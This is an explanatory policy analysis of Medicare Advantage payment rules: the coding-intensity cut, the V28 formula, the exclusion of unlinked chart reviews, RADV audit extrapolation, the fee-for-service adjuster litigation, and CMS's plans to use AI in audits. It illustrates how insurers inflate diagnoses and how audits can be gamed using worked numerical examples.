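A few commenters asked CMS to apply the cut only to the part of the score that comes from diagnoses, since insurers can't change a member's age. CMS replied that the law requires it to adjust risk scores. Their proposal would help Plan A very little. If age and sex account for 0.45 of each plan's score, a cut to only the diagnosis part that saved the same amount would reduce Plan A's shortfall from $708 to $670.

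The adjustment saves more than $30 billion in 2026, based on MedPAC's $22 billion estimate for the remaining 4%. But it didn't stop coding from growing. The cut reached 5.9% in 2018, and Correa and Patil note that 2018 and 2019 were the last years in which the remaining coding difference raised payments by only 4%. By 2022 the difference raised them by about 10%. Coding might have grown faster without the cut, but the arithmetic above gives little reason to think so.

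### How V28 repriced diagnoses

In 2024, CMS began to phase in a revised formula called V28, which fully replaced the previous version, V24, in 2026. V28 removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes that were especially easy to inflate, according to Adler and colleagues. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* (Marr, Ryan and Meyers, 2026) gives protein-calorie malnutrition and angina as examples of conditions that no longer raise payment.

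CMS also gave some milder and more severe forms of a disease the same coefficient. For a person over 65 who lives at home and has no Medicaid, V24 added 0.302 for diabetes with chronic complications and 0.105 for diabetes without them. V28 adds 0.166 for either, so an insurer no longer gains by changing one code to the other. The change targets MA plans' tendency to record diabetes as complicated.

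The change also gave insurers less reason to look for complications of diabetes and more reason to look for people whose blood sugar is just over the diagnostic threshold. Once each coefficient is divided by its model's 2024 normalization factor (1.146 for V24 and 1.015 for V28), complicated diabetes is worth 38% less than before and uncomplicated diabetes is worth nearly 80% more. Equal coefficients also lose some accuracy, because complicated diabetes usually costs more to treat. Separate categories, such as the one for kidney disease, make up for only part of the loss.

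In V28, CMS also replaced 2015 spending data with 2019 data and rebuilt the categories around the current list of diagnosis codes. These changes were unrelated to discretion in coding, so an insurer could lose money under V28 without having coded aggressively.

### Who lost most

Marr and colleagues ran the diagnoses from a 20% sample of 2021 MA encounter records through both formulas. Average risk scores were 5.8% lower under V28, but the reductions were very uneven.

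| Group | Change in risk score under V28 |
|---|---|
| SCAN | −17.9% |
| UnitedHealthcare | −8% |
| Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan | about 0% |
| Insurers outside the ten largest | −2.8% |
| HMOs (plans that mostly limit members to a network of doctors) | −7.8% |
| PPOs (plans that also cover doctors outside the network) | −1.9% |
| Plans with five stars for quality | −10.3% |
| Plans with the largest share of Hispanic members | −10.8% |

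If payments fell by the same 5.8%, the savings in 2026 would be more than $30 billion. This is a projection, because Marr and colleagues held diagnoses at their 2021 level.

On average, V28 made the largest cuts to the contracts that coded most heavily. For each additional point of estimated coding intensity, a contract lost about 0.3 points more. Taken at face value, this means V28 removes roughly 30% of a heavy coder's advantage. Part of this relationship may be automatic, because a contract with a high score under the old formula can lose more, whether that score reflects sicker members or heavier coding. Marr and colleagues acknowledge that, for a single contract, their measure of coding intensity may capture real differences in illness.

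The size of an insurer's loss is therefore a poor guide to its conduct. SCAN, a nonprofit insurer based in California, lost more than twice the percentage that UnitedHealthcare did, but Senate investigators singled out UnitedHealthcare for its coding. V28 is still an improvement on the uniform cut, because it took almost nothing from some insurers and a great deal from others, and the difference is at least somewhat related to how they code.

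### Whether coding gains have resumed

MedPAC projects a seven-point fall in coding intensity from 2023 to 2026 and attributes most of it to V28. The latest scores used in that projection are from 2024, when V28 counted for only a third of each score. Nobody has yet published an estimate based on actual scores from a year in which V28 applied in full. MedPAC warns that coding may change as insurers adapt.

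In the first year of the phase-in, scores fell at some of the insurers most exposed to V28, including SCAN, Kaiser and Cigna, and rose at less exposed insurers such as CVS and Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan. Marr and colleagues take this as some evidence that insurers couldn't adapt immediately. But scores would also have fallen if the exposed insurers had partly adapted, so the evidence rules out only a quick and complete recovery.

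CMS's figures suggest that coding gains have continued at a slower pace. CMS expects MA scores to rise by 2.5% in 2027 because of the underlying coding trend, which it calculates from the latest three years of data. Scores in traditional Medicare rose by 1.8% a year from 2022 to 2025. The 0.7-percentage-point difference matches MedPAC's latest estimate of how fast coding intensity is growing, though the figures may not cover exactly the same periods.

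Insurers would need ten years to regain the seven points they have lost since 2023 at 0.7 points a year, or between four and five years at the earlier rate of 1.6 points. After the 5.9% cut, the remaining difference stayed low for two years and then more than doubled, which is a reason to expect some acceleration.

### The update that CMS proposed and dropped

In January 2026, CMS proposed to recalculate the V28 coefficients using newer data, with diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024. The coefficients for lung disease and for kidney disease would each have fallen by an average of 14.3%, and those for metabolic conditions by 8%. CMS says the main cause was more intensive coding in traditional Medicare. When doctors there start to record milder cases, the average cost of a recorded case falls, which lowers the coefficient.

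An MA insurer can't easily resist this kind of update through coding, because the data come from traditional Medicare, which it doesn't run. But unusual spending in traditional Medicare can distort the coefficients. Spending there on skin substitutes, which are products for treating wounds, had soared by 2024 and would have raised the coefficients for skin conditions by 42.9%. When CMS reran the calculation with prices for these products 90% lower, the increase was 9.5%. Extremely high spending on skin substitutes for only about 56,000 people would have made skin conditions much more profitable for every MA plan to record.

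In April, CMS dropped the update for 2027. It also agreed to some commenters' suggestion to calculate the normalization factor from four years of data instead of five, which lowered the factor from 1.083 to 1.079. CMS's published figures imply that the first decision was worth nearly $10 billion to insurers and the second about $2 billion. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments*, the delayed update is the main reason the average payment increase for 2027 grew from 0.09% in the proposal to 2.48%, or more than $13 billion. Insurers can therefore gain by influencing the formula as well as the diagnoses that go into it.

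### Closing the unlinked route

The same January proposal would have excluded all diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews starting in 2027. CMS projected net savings of $7.12 billion that year. Insurers that rely heavily on these reviews stood to lose the most. David Windley, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, considered UnitedHealth's MA business the most exposed per member, according to Healthcare Dive.

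The April announcement kept the exclusion with one exception. An insurer can still use unlinked reviews for a member who switched from a different MA company, because the insurer may not have the records needed to link the diagnosis to an earlier visit. The exception shrinks the policy's cut to average payments from 1.78% to 1.53%. CMS projects net savings of $6.84 billion in 2027.

Nobody has observed any savings yet. Payments from January to June 2027 will still include the unlinked diagnoses, according to the CMS memo *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information* (Rajan, 2026). In July, CMS will apply the exclusion and correct the earlier payments. Insurers also have until at least January 31, 2028 to submit data on 2026 visits, which determine 2027 payments.

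Insurers have several ways to keep the money. One commenter warned CMS that insurers could turn unlinked reviews into linked ones, and for some diagnoses this would be easy. Insurers submitted 88.8 million unlinked records in 2023. CMS could match about 13 million of them (15%) to a recorded visit with the same member and billing provider within three days, and software can do that matching cheaply.

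For the other 85%, an insurer could submit the missing encounter record if an eligible visit took place. CMS accepts such records even if nobody billed for the visit, and it says insurers should already have been submitting them. If there was no eligible visit, the insurer could send the suspected diagnosis to the member's doctor or a home-visit nurse, who might record it at a new visit. Insurers learned of the proposal in January 2026, so they had most of the year to arrange these visits.

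CMS believes that a large majority of the unlinked records either belong to visits that insurers should have reported or can be linked to visits already on file. If so, much of the projected savings could disappear. CMS adjusted its estimate for items such as the share of savings that goes to premiums, but it doesn't mention adjusting for changes in how insurers submit diagnoses. If insurers recovered half of the lost payments, the savings would fall to about $3.4 billion.

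The exclusion could still be worthwhile because a linked diagnosis gives an auditor a particular visit to check. CMS says it adopted the policy for data integrity, not to achieve a specific effect on risk scores. By that standard, an insurer that links a well-supported diagnosis to a real visit complies, even if CMS saves no money on that diagnosis.

To see how insurers responded, researchers could count linked reviews, newly submitted visits without a bill, and home assessments from 2026. They should also examine reviews of members who changed insurers, since insurers are still paid for those without a link. The number of such members may grow because insurers are withdrawing more plans for 2027 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Here's how much insurers are cutting Medicare Advantage plans for 2027*).

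### Two years of diagnoses and no home assessments

The No UPCODE Act, a bill by Senators Bill Cassidy and Jeff Merkley, would require CMS to use two years of diagnoses, as MedPAC recommends, and to exclude diagnoses collected from health risk assessments and chart reviews.

A second year of data helps because it fills gaps in traditional Medicare's records. Suppose 100 people in traditional Medicare and 100 in an MA plan have the same lasting condition. In any one year, doctors in traditional Medicare record it for 70 people, while the MA plan records it for 95, which is 36% more. If CMS counted a diagnosis from either of two years and cases were missed at random each year, traditional Medicare would have 91 cases on record and the MA plan nearly 100, or about 10% more. The real improvement would be smaller, because a person who avoids doctors one year often avoids them the next.

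The drawback is that a false diagnosis would raise payments for two years instead of one, as would a true diagnosis of an illness from which the patient soon recovered. An insurer could also save money by visiting each chronically ill member only every other year while receiving the same payments, but some members might then get less attention.

Excluding HRAs in 2023 would have saved at most about $15 billion, the amount CMS paid for conditions recorded only in those assessments. Insurers would try to get those conditions recorded elsewhere, just as they could with unlinked reviews. A nurse who found signs of heart failure during a home visit could book the member an appointment with a doctor, who would record the diagnosis again. Some of these appointments would lead to useful treatment, while others would mainly serve to preserve the payment.

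The exclusion would also be hard to define. When an assessment is part of an annual wellness visit, an insurer could leave the visit unchanged and stop calling that part an assessment. A rule requiring evidence of treatment would be harder to evade, but it could encourage unnecessary prescriptions, and insurers would receive no payment for real conditions that need only monitoring.

### A different cut for each insurer

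Several commenters asked CMS to replace the uniform 5.9% cut with larger cuts for insurers that code more intensively. In the earlier example, no cut for Plan A and a 13% cut for Plan B would give both plans the correct $12,000. Plan B would gain nothing from its extra diagnoses, so it would have no reason to pay for the searches. CMS declined for 2027, saying, based on its analysis, that the uniform minimum was sufficient.

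It is hard to tell whether a plan's risk scores are higher because it records more diagnoses or because its members are sicker. If Plan B's members really were 15% sicker, the 13% cut would leave it with $12,000 for $13,800 of care, and it would do better financially if its sickest members left. CMS began adjusting payments for health to prevent this. Estimates for a single insurer are also less reliable than the national average, because differences in health are less likely to cancel out.

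Setting cuts by tier would reduce the effect of small errors but give insurers a reason to stay just below each boundary. An insurer in the middle of a tier could still code more without taking a larger cut. Johnson lists a tiered cut based on the parent company's coding level, which would at least prevent an insurer from shifting members between its own contracts to reach a lower tier.

CMS already adjusts by type of plan in Medicare's drug benefit. Insurers that sell only drug coverage have little influence over which diagnoses doctors submit, while MA insurers have a great deal. For 2027, CMS estimates separate coefficients for the two types and divides scores by 1.109 for MA drug plans and 1.005 for stand-alone plans. Commenters who supported the change said it corrects past cost predictions that were too high for MA plans and too low for stand-alone plans. But all MA drug plans face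 the same formula, so those that code lightly still subsidize those that code heavily.

### Asking patients

CMS could also survey members about their health to pay for needs that no doctor had recorded. It does this on a small scale for PACE, a program that provides medical and social care to frail older people, and for some plans that serve people with both Medicare and Medicaid. The survey asks about difficulty with everyday activities such as bathing and dressing. CMS uses the answers to adjust payments for frailty, which covers costs that diagnoses and demographics don't explain.

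An insurer can influence survey answers, though less easily than it can change a code in its own records. PACE organizations told CMS that few participants with dementia respond, so the survey may miss some of the people who need the most care. They asked CMS to let them proactively offer these participants help to complete the survey. CMS refused because scores could then depend on which organizations gave the most help. It also rejected a request from some plans to survey only members who need a nursing home level of care.

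Both requests may have been sincere. But if survey answers determined a large share of Medicare Advantage payments, insurers would have a strong incentive to help members, particularly the sickest, fill in the forms. The survey would also have to reach enough members of every plan to be reliable. And people's views of their own health depend on more than their medical needs.

### Estimating need from other data

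Another option is to estimate the coefficients from MA members instead of people in traditional Medicare. These coefficients would reflect how networks and prior authorization affect what MA plans spend on each illness, and would account for the milder cases that MA plans record. Johnson expects such a model could make payments to individual plans more accurate, although the incentive to add diagnoses would remain, because an insurer that coded more than its competitors would still be paid more for the same patients.

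If CMS measured spending by what insurers pay doctors, insurers could also gain some influence over the coefficients. UnitedHealth, for example, owns medical practices, and a company of its size could raise some coefficients by paying its own clinics more for treating certain conditions. CMS could largely prevent this by valuing each service at a standard price, but the coefficients would then not reflect the prices insurers pay.

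A formula could also use information other than diagnoses, such as prescriptions, hospital stays or test results. MedPAC is considering these and machine learning methods that might predict spending better than the current simple formula. Prescriptions and laboratory results have been useful in research on coding because insurers' payments didn't depend on them. If payments did depend on them, an insurer might encourage doctors to prescribe a cheap drug that raised the payment, or to order more tests to find borderline results.

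Hospital use is hard to fake, but basing payments on it can penalize good care, as Medicare's 2000 formula did. A complex machine learning model would be harder for CMS to explain and for insurers to challenge. Its complexity might also make it harder to game at first, but an insurer with enough data could train its own model to find which changes raise the payment.

Johnson also lists a formula that uses diagnoses from the payment year, which would come closer to paying for illness as it occurs. The list also includes extra payments for members with very high costs, which would reduce an insurer's losses on them. Both options would weaken an insurer's reason to keep costs down. MedPAC has not published results for any of these options, but a chapter could appear in June 2027.

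### Whether the changes cut benefits

Insurers argue that repeated changes to the formula harm their members. After the January proposal, their trade association, AHIP, warned of benefit cuts and higher costs for 35 million people. Its February comments supported using newer data and limiting unlinked reviews, but argued that the combined changes and low growth in payment rates would leave funding well below the cost of care. A real cut in payments has to come out of members' benefits, insurers' profits, administrative spending or payments for care.

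Insurers seem to have absorbed most of the revenue lost under V28. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that supports tighter MA payment rules, cites evidence that plans absorbed more than three quarters of it and left benefits, cost sharing and premiums largely unchanged. Marr and colleagues cite earlier research on MA revenue losses that found modest reductions in benefits. Average rebates, which help fund members' benefits, rose from $1,426 per member in 2020 to $2,388 in 2026, according to Correa and Patil, though they might have risen further without V28.

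MA also remains profitable. *Is the Sky Falling in Medicare Advantage?*, from CHIR, a health insurance research center at Georgetown University, puts average gross margins at $194 per member per month, higher than in any other health insurance market that state regulators track. This comparison somewhat overstates MA's relative profitability, because MA members are older and cost more to cover, and gross margins don't subtract administrative costs.

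The insurers have a stronger argument about plan closures. Meiselbach (2026) found that about one in ten members of HMO and PPO plans had to leave their plan in 2026 because it withdrew from their market. The study lists changes to payment and risk adjustment as possible causes, along with unexpectedly heavy use of care. Some insurers have blamed V28 directly.

The pattern of closures suggests that V28 wasn't the main cause. Members were more likely to lose their plan if they were in a PPO, a smaller insurer's plan or a plan with a lower quality rating. V28 reduced scores less for all three groups. *Disruptions in Medicare Advantage Coverage in 2026* (2026), a summary from the research organization RAND, reports that smaller insurers accounted for almost half of the members who had to leave their plans. Small insurers may be less able to survive even a small cut, but V28 alone should have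 caused more closures among large HMOs.

*Medicare Advantage in 2026* (Dries, Brake and Bulat, 2026) reports that MA gained 1.1 million members that year, or 3.1%, which doesn't suggest a collapse. The seven largest insurers began to lose market share in 2024, when the V28 phase-in started, and smaller insurers grew by nearly 10% in 2026. V28 may have reduced the advantage of companies with large coding operations, although the timing alone can't establish this.

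Later changes may make the effect of the diagnosis formula even harder to isolate. In November 2025, CMS asked the public for ideas on changing the risk adjustment model, according to the law firm Crowell. CMS's proposed rule for 2028, published on November 20, 2026, would cut payments tied to quality ratings by more than $100 billion over ten years, according to *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). CMS separately proposed changes to its audits that month. It normally sets the diagnosis formula in a yearly notice, which came out in late January in 2026, so insurers are still waiting for the 2028 coefficients.

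## Audits of medical records and automation on both sides

An audit can take money back from the insurers whose diagnoses don't match their members' medical records, whereas a change to the payment formula also affects insurers that code carefully. CMS's audit program, Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV), has recovered very little so far. When CMS announced a large expansion of the program in May 2025, it said its last significant recovery had followed an audit of payments from 2007.

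### How an audit works

CMS audits contracts, each of which can cover several of an insurer's plans. It used to audit about 60 a year, but under the 2025 expansion it intends to audit every eligible contract, or about 550 a year. Auditing every contract means CMS doesn't have to guess who is cheating, but it uses coders' time on insurers with little to find. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Insurers Prepare to Fight RADV Rule*, Ceci Connolly, who heads a group of nonprofit insurers, complains that CMS's audit rule is very costly and fails to target the worst violations. If CMS had a reliable ranking of plans by their willingness to inflate diagnoses, it could use it to decide where to take larger samples.

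CMS next draws a random sample of the contract's members, between 35 and 200 under the 2025 plan, depending on the contract's size. The insurer must send medical records that support the conditions CMS paid for. It collects them from doctors and hospitals, sometimes years after the visit, and chooses which ones to submit, up to a limit that CMS sets. One good record is enough to support a condition, so an insurer has an advantage if its software can search all of a member's notes for the clearest passage.

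A coder working for CMS then checks that each record comes from an eligible visit in the right year, that a clinician signed it, and that it supports a code in the category CMS paid for. The diagnosis on the doctor's claim doesn't count as evidence. If no record supports a condition, CMS recalculates the member's risk score without it. For the man in the earlier payment example, an unsupported heart failure diagnosis would mean an overpayment of $4,995. As Crowell & Moring's *CMS Announces and Solicits Comments on Expanded RADV Audit Methodology* explains, CMS adds up the errors in the sample to get an error rate and can then apply that rate to the whole contract, which is called extrapolation.

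The insurer can appeal both the coders' decisions and the calculation of what it owes. According to the Becker's article *CMS proposes new Medicare Advantage audit appeals process*, the two appeals used to run at the same time, which CMS said could lead to inconsistent decisions. For example, an insurer might get a diagnosis reinstated after another official had already approved a repayment that assumed it was wrong. In 2023 CMS proposed hearing the appeals one after the other, which makes such conflicts less likely but takes longer.

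### Why extrapolation decides what an audit is worth

Suppose a plan has 100,000 members and CMS samples 200 of them. The coders find that 16 have an unsupported condition that raised the payment for each by $5,000, and the other 184 have no errors. The overpayment in the sample is $80,000, or $400 per member. If CMS can recover only what it found, the plan repays $80,000. If CMS extrapolates to all members, the plan owes about $40 million.

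But another sample of 200 members could easily have included ten errors or 22 by chance. Auditors usually allow for this by calculating a range of plausible averages and demanding only the amount at the bottom. The more certain they want to be that they aren't asking for too much, the wider they make the range.

| Method | Repayment |
|---|---|
| Sampled members only | $80,000 |
| Whole plan, bottom of the 99% range | $15.3 million |
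| Whole plan, bottom of the 90% range | $24.2 million |
| Whole plan, no allowance | $40 million |

CMS planned in 2012 to use the 99% range, and the government's inspector general uses the 90% range in its own audits. The choice between them is worth almost $9 million in this example. CMS's 2023 audit rule, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage*, left the agency free to use any statistically valid method.

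Small samples protect small plans even more. If a plan had 5,000 members with the same rate of errors and CMS sampled 35 of them, the estimated overpayment would be $2 million. At the bottom of the 90% range, the plan would owe about $114,000.

Insurers object to extrapolation. In a court brief, America's Health Insurance Plans and Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (2026) cite an inspector general's audit of MMM Healthcare that turned about $165,000 of overpayments in a sample into an estimate of $59 million for the contract. They argue that such demands, in this case more than 350 times the overpayments found, may bear no relation to the actual error. A high ratio only means the auditors sampled a small part of the membership. In the invented plan the ratio is 500 to 1, and $40 million is still the best estimate as long as the sample is random and the coders are right. A better objection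 is that extrapolation also multiplies the coders' mistakes. If they wrongly reject one $5,000 diagnosis in the invented plan's sample, the estimate rises by $2.5 million.

Audits don't deter plans without extrapolation, because a plan that gained $40 million from unsupported diagnoses would repay 0.2% of it even if CMS audited the plan every year. Extrapolation deters plans only if audits are also likely. When CMS audited about 60 of 550 contracts a year, the same plan had roughly an 11% chance of an audit, so its expected repayment with extrapolation would have been $2.6 million at the 90% allowance.

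Even if an audit were certain, this plan would keep $15.8 million, because RADV recovers overpayments but doesn't add the heavier penalties of the False Claims Act.

In the earlier example, each chart review cost $5, and reviewers' mistakes alone brought in an average of $10 per chart. To stop the insurer from reviewing charts that almost never contained the condition, CMS would have to recover more than 70% of the money from those mistakes, but an audit with the 90% allowance recovers only 61% in the invented plan. So even if CMS audited every contract and extrapolated every result, some insurers could still have a reason to tolerate sloppy searches.

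### The dispute over the fee-for-service adjuster

CMS calculates its payment coefficients from diagnoses on claims in traditional, or fee-for-service (FFS), Medicare. Insurers' main legal objection is based on the fact that medical records don't support all of those diagnoses either. In 2012 CMS said it would allow for this with an "FFS adjuster". Avalere's *Overview and Implications of CMS's Proposed Changes to MA RADV* (2022) describes the adjuster as a permissible level of error, with CMS recovering payments only for errors above that level.

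A hypothetical example shows why insurers want it. Suppose 100 people in traditional Medicare have the same diagnosis code on their claims. Eighty are ill and cost $5,000 extra each, while the other 20 have no support for the code in their records and cost nothing extra. CMS sees $400,000 of extra spending for 100 codes, so it pays MA plans $4,000 per code. The table shows two plans that each submit 100 codes.

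| | 20 codes unsupported | 40 codes unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| CMS pays | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| The condition costs the plan | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Plan keeps after an audit without the adjuster | $320,000 | $240,000 |
| Plan keeps after an audit with the adjuster | $400,000 | $320,000 |

The plan with 20 unsupported codes has the same error rate as traditional Medicare, and CMS paid it the right amount. An audit without the adjuster would leave it $80,000 short. The adjuster prevents that shortfall and still makes the other plan return most of its overpayment. Insurers are right about this arithmetic. They also argue that the law requires the adjuster, because Congress told CMS to ensure "actuarial equivalence", meaning that payments for a group of members should match the expected cost of covering the same people in traditional Medicare.

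In 2018, CMS proposed to drop the adjuster, citing its own study, which found that errors in traditional Medicare claims had no systematic effect on MA risk scores or payments. CMS also said it would be unfair to correct such an error only for the plans it audited. Insurers complained that CMS had withheld the study's data. After they received the data, they said they found conversion errors, a poor choice of sample size and inconsistent comparisons.

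In its 2023 final rule, CMS instead said that actuarial equivalence doesn't apply to RADV audits. It also said it would be unreasonable to read the law as requiring a discount on recoveries when another part of the same law requires CMS to cut MA risk scores for coding intensity.

The second of these reasons is weak on its own. The cut for coding intensity allows for MA plans recording more conditions than traditional Medicare does, whereas the adjuster allows for codes that records don't support. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, drew the same distinction in 2021, as America's Health Insurance Plans and Blue Cross Blue Shield Association note. But the court ruled against the insurer in that case, holding that actuarial equivalence doesn't limit an insurer's duty to return payments it knows are unsupported, because the requirement applies to groups and the duty applies to individual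 payments. The associations reply that an extrapolated audit does concern a group, and the court described contract-level audits as materially different.

The insurers' economic argument is incomplete. Unsupported codes in traditional Medicare's claims lower payments to MA plans, but the diagnoses missing from those claims raise them, as explained earlier. According to Healthcare Dive, Humana argued that plans need the adjuster because doctors in traditional Medicare may have little incentive to record every condition. That is true, but it is one reason MA payments are too high. Even after the 5.9% cut, coding does not leave MA as a whole underpaid.

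The adjuster matters most for an insurer that codes as lightly as traditional Medicare does. Such an insurer already loses money from the cut and would lose more in an audit without the adjuster. In June 2025 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association suggested that CMS audit traditional Medicare claims from the same dates in the same way and use the result as a benchmark. This would be a good idea even if the law doesn't require it, because it would measure an error whose size is now disputed.

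### From the 2023 rule to the 2026 proposal

The 2023 rule allowed CMS to extrapolate audit results for payments from 2018 onward, but not for 2011 to 2017. CMS expected the rule to affect nearly $5 billion of payments over ten years. Humana sued over the rule that year in federal court in Texas.

CMS expanded the audits while the case was pending. In May 2025 it announced that it would audit all eligible contracts for payment years 2018 to 2024 and finish by early 2026. It planned to increase its team of coders from 40 to about 2,000 by September 2025.

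On September 25, 2025, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled for Humana and struck down the 2023 rule. According to Midpage's case summary, *Humana Inc. v. Becerra* (2025), the final rule was not a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. CMS had invited comments on its study but then justified the rule by saying that actuarial equivalence didn't apply, a claim insurers had no chance to dispute. The judge didn't decide whether an audit without an adjuster would be lawful if CMS followed the right procedure.

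CMS filed its appeal on November 21, 2025, according to the Georgetown Litigation Tracker. The government argues that the two versions of the rule differ only in how their introductions explain CMS's reasoning. Economists and Health Policy Scholars (2026) filed a brief supporting the government. AGG, the law firm that filed the brief for them, says they consider RADV audits critical for finding unsupported codes and recovering improper payments. The Fifth Circuit's *Scheduling Order* (2026) set oral argument for October 5, 2026, and the appeal still appears to be pending. Even the insurers' associations describe the question before the court as narrow and procedural, so the decision may not settle the dispute over the adjuster.

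CMS has continued to audit. As of May 2026, it had recently listed 471 contracts for audits of 2020 payments, so it had missed its target of finishing all audits through 2024 by early 2026. The associations complain that CMS has also changed the sampling, the limits on records and the hardship exemptions through guidance, without asking for public comment.

On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed further changes to RADV as part of a large anti-fraud rule called CRUSH (Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare). CMS estimates that the audit changes could bring in an average of about $9 billion per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026), which doesn't explain how the audits would change. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. The judge objected to how CMS adopted the 2023 rule, so a new proposal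 with a new comment period could let CMS restore much of the old policy even if it loses the appeal.

The estimate of $9 billion a year is about 18 times what CMS expected to recover under the 2023 rule. Auditing 550 contracts instead of 60 would multiply recoveries by only about nine if all contracts were alike, so CMS must either expect to recover more per contract or have started from a different baseline. The estimate isn't absurd, since it comes to about $258 per MA member, less than the $400 average error in the invented plan. But CMS has no record of recovering close to $9 billion in a year.

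The audits also seem to account for most of what the CRUSH rule is supposed to save. *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (Vaidya, 2026) puts the total at $90 billion over the next decade, which equals ten payment years at $9 billion each. The two figures may cover different years, so the match could be partly a coincidence.

Investors appear to have taken the proposal seriously. Two days after it came out, Humana's shares fell by 13% and UnitedHealth's by 10%, according to EconoTimes' *UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS Shares Fall After CMS Audit Proposal* (2026). EconoTimes took those figures from a promotional news release, and the shares may have fallen for other reasons.

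### The inspector general's audits

The inspector general of the US health department runs separate audits of MA plans, many of which target diagnoses that are likely to be wrong. For example, one claim from a doctor's office might list an acute stroke for a member who had no hospital stay that year. People who have just had a stroke usually go to the hospital, so the member may have had the stroke years earlier, in which case the office should have used a code for a past stroke, which doesn't raise payment.

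In September 2026 the inspector general released audits of HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that both plans frequently exaggerated their members' health needs, which led to almost $180 million in overpayments over two years.

A targeted audit can't give an error rate for a whole plan, let alone for MA, because the auditors look where they expect to find mistakes. Unlike a RADV audit, the one in the stroke example begins with a mismatch between the diagnosis and the care the member received, which is better evidence of whether the member was ill than a sentence in a note. But the inspector general can only recommend that a plan repay the money, and the plan can dispute the findings.

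### What CMS does with AI

CMS has explained how it would like to use AI more clearly than how it already does. In the May 2025 announcement, it said advanced systems would review medical records and flag unsupported diagnoses, which human coders would then verify.

Nine months later, CMS's *Request for Information (RFI) Related to Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare* (2026) asked the public which AI tools, including commercial ones, best help human coders with large volumes of records. It asked how a tool should learn from coders' corrections, avoid "hallucinations", and display its suggestions to reviewers, and what the software costs. It also asked whether any tools address both overpayments and underpayments and could be used to oversee insurers.

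These questions are sensible, but CMS would probably not have needed to ask most of them if it already had a system working at full scale. It may have been using one on a smaller scale. CMS doesn't appear to have published how often any AI tool in RADV wrongly flags a diagnosis or misses an unsupported one.

The same request describes a "high-tech" Fraud Defense Operations Center, which CMS set up in 2025 and credits with saving $1.8 billion that year by more quickly suspending payments to suspect providers such as laboratories. Those savings don't show that CMS can use software to judge whether a doctor's note supports a diagnosis of heart failure.

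If CMS has coders review only the diagnoses that its software flags, they can correct false alarms but will never find the errors that the software missed. If the software tends to miss a particular kind of error, insurers could make that error with little risk of being caught. CMS could guard against this by also giving coders a random sample of unflagged diagnoses, without telling them which diagnoses were flagged.

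If auditors bought a commercial product, an insurer could buy the same one, run it on its own records before submitting them, and see which diagnoses would fail. An honest insurer would withdraw those codes, but another might get the notes rewritten until they passed.

### What an audit measures

CMS checks diagnoses against medical records because it can't examine the members. The audit is therefore a second proxy for members' health, and insurers can optimize for it as they did for the diagnoses.

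Suppose an insurer submits 1,000 diagnoses, and 900 of the patients have the condition. The "before" column shows how well the notes support the codes. The insurer then introduces software that prompts doctors to write fuller notes, and the "after" column shows the results.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has the condition, record supports it | 850 | 890 |
| Patient has the condition, record doesn't support it | 50 | 10 |
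| Patient doesn't have it, record supports it | 60 | 90 |
| Patient doesn't have it, record doesn't support it | 40 | 10 |
| Error rate in an audit | 9% | 2% |
| Diagnoses that are wrong | 10% | 10% |

The audit's error rate falls from 9% to 2%, but the share of wrong diagnoses does not change. The first audit looked accurate only because two kinds of mistakes nearly canceled out. It missed 60 wrong diagnoses and rejected 50 correct ones because doctors had written too little or forgotten to sign.

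Insurers have a fair complaint about those 50. A patient with heart failure still has it when a note is incomplete, and the insurer still pays for the care. Software that prompts doctors to document such cases properly is useful, but the same prompts also help with the 30 wrong diagnoses that moved into the supported group.

To tell these cases apart, CMS would need evidence from outside the note, such as prescriptions, laboratory results or hospital stays. Re-examining a random sample of patients would be the most direct check, but it would have to happen soon after the diagnosis, because an examination several years later can't show whether someone had mild depression at the time.

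### Software for passing audits

Vendors market coding software as producing "audit-ready" or "defensible" diagnoses. Much of it checks notes against a rule of thumb called MEAT (monitor, evaluate, assess, treat). A note should show that the clinician did at least one of the four for each condition. "Diabetes" in a list of old problems would fail, while "diabetes, blood sugar stable, continue metformin" would pass. The software can also link each code to the passage that supports it, check for a signature and the right type of visit, and warn the insurer if something is missing.

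The insurer can respond to a warning by deleting the code, which lowers its payment, or by asking the doctor to add the missing detail, which protects the payment. Both make the insurer's records easier to defend in an audit, so a vendor can truthfully advertise either. An insurer that wants revenue will prefer a tool that makes it easier to ask the doctor for the detail.

Doctors may also add details that don't mean much. A doctor can write "Heart failure, stable, continue current plan" in a few seconds, and a language model can draft it faster. Even if the sentence is accurate, an auditor can't tell whether the doctor examined the patient's heart or accepted a suggested line.

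No published study seems to have measured how these tools affect audit results or the accuracy of diagnoses. The closest evidence is UnitedHealth's finding that records supported 97% of its home-visit diagnoses, but that review covered a program rather than a tool and had no comparison group. An insurer could run a fairly simple test by giving the software to a random half of its clinics and having independent doctors examine some patients from each half within a few weeks. If the software improves accuracy, the clinics that use it should have fewer wrong diagnoses as well as better notes. A useful test would also count how many codes the insurer deleted after a warning and how many it kept by changing the note.

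### How fast each side moves

By May 2026, CMS had listed the contracts for its audits of 2020 payments. Those payments were based on diagnoses from 2019, so the auditors are asking for notes that are about seven years old and were written well before ChatGPT came out. An insurer can change the instructions to its chart-search software in an afternoon, but if the same delay continues, audits of 2026 payments will not begin until 2032. Those audits would be the first to cover diagnoses from 2025, when many more doctors had AI scribes.

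Delay also makes repayment cheaper. An insurer that earned 5% a year on the money and owed no interest could cover a $24.2 million repayment due in seven years by setting aside $17.2 million today. The managers who approved the coding may have left by then.

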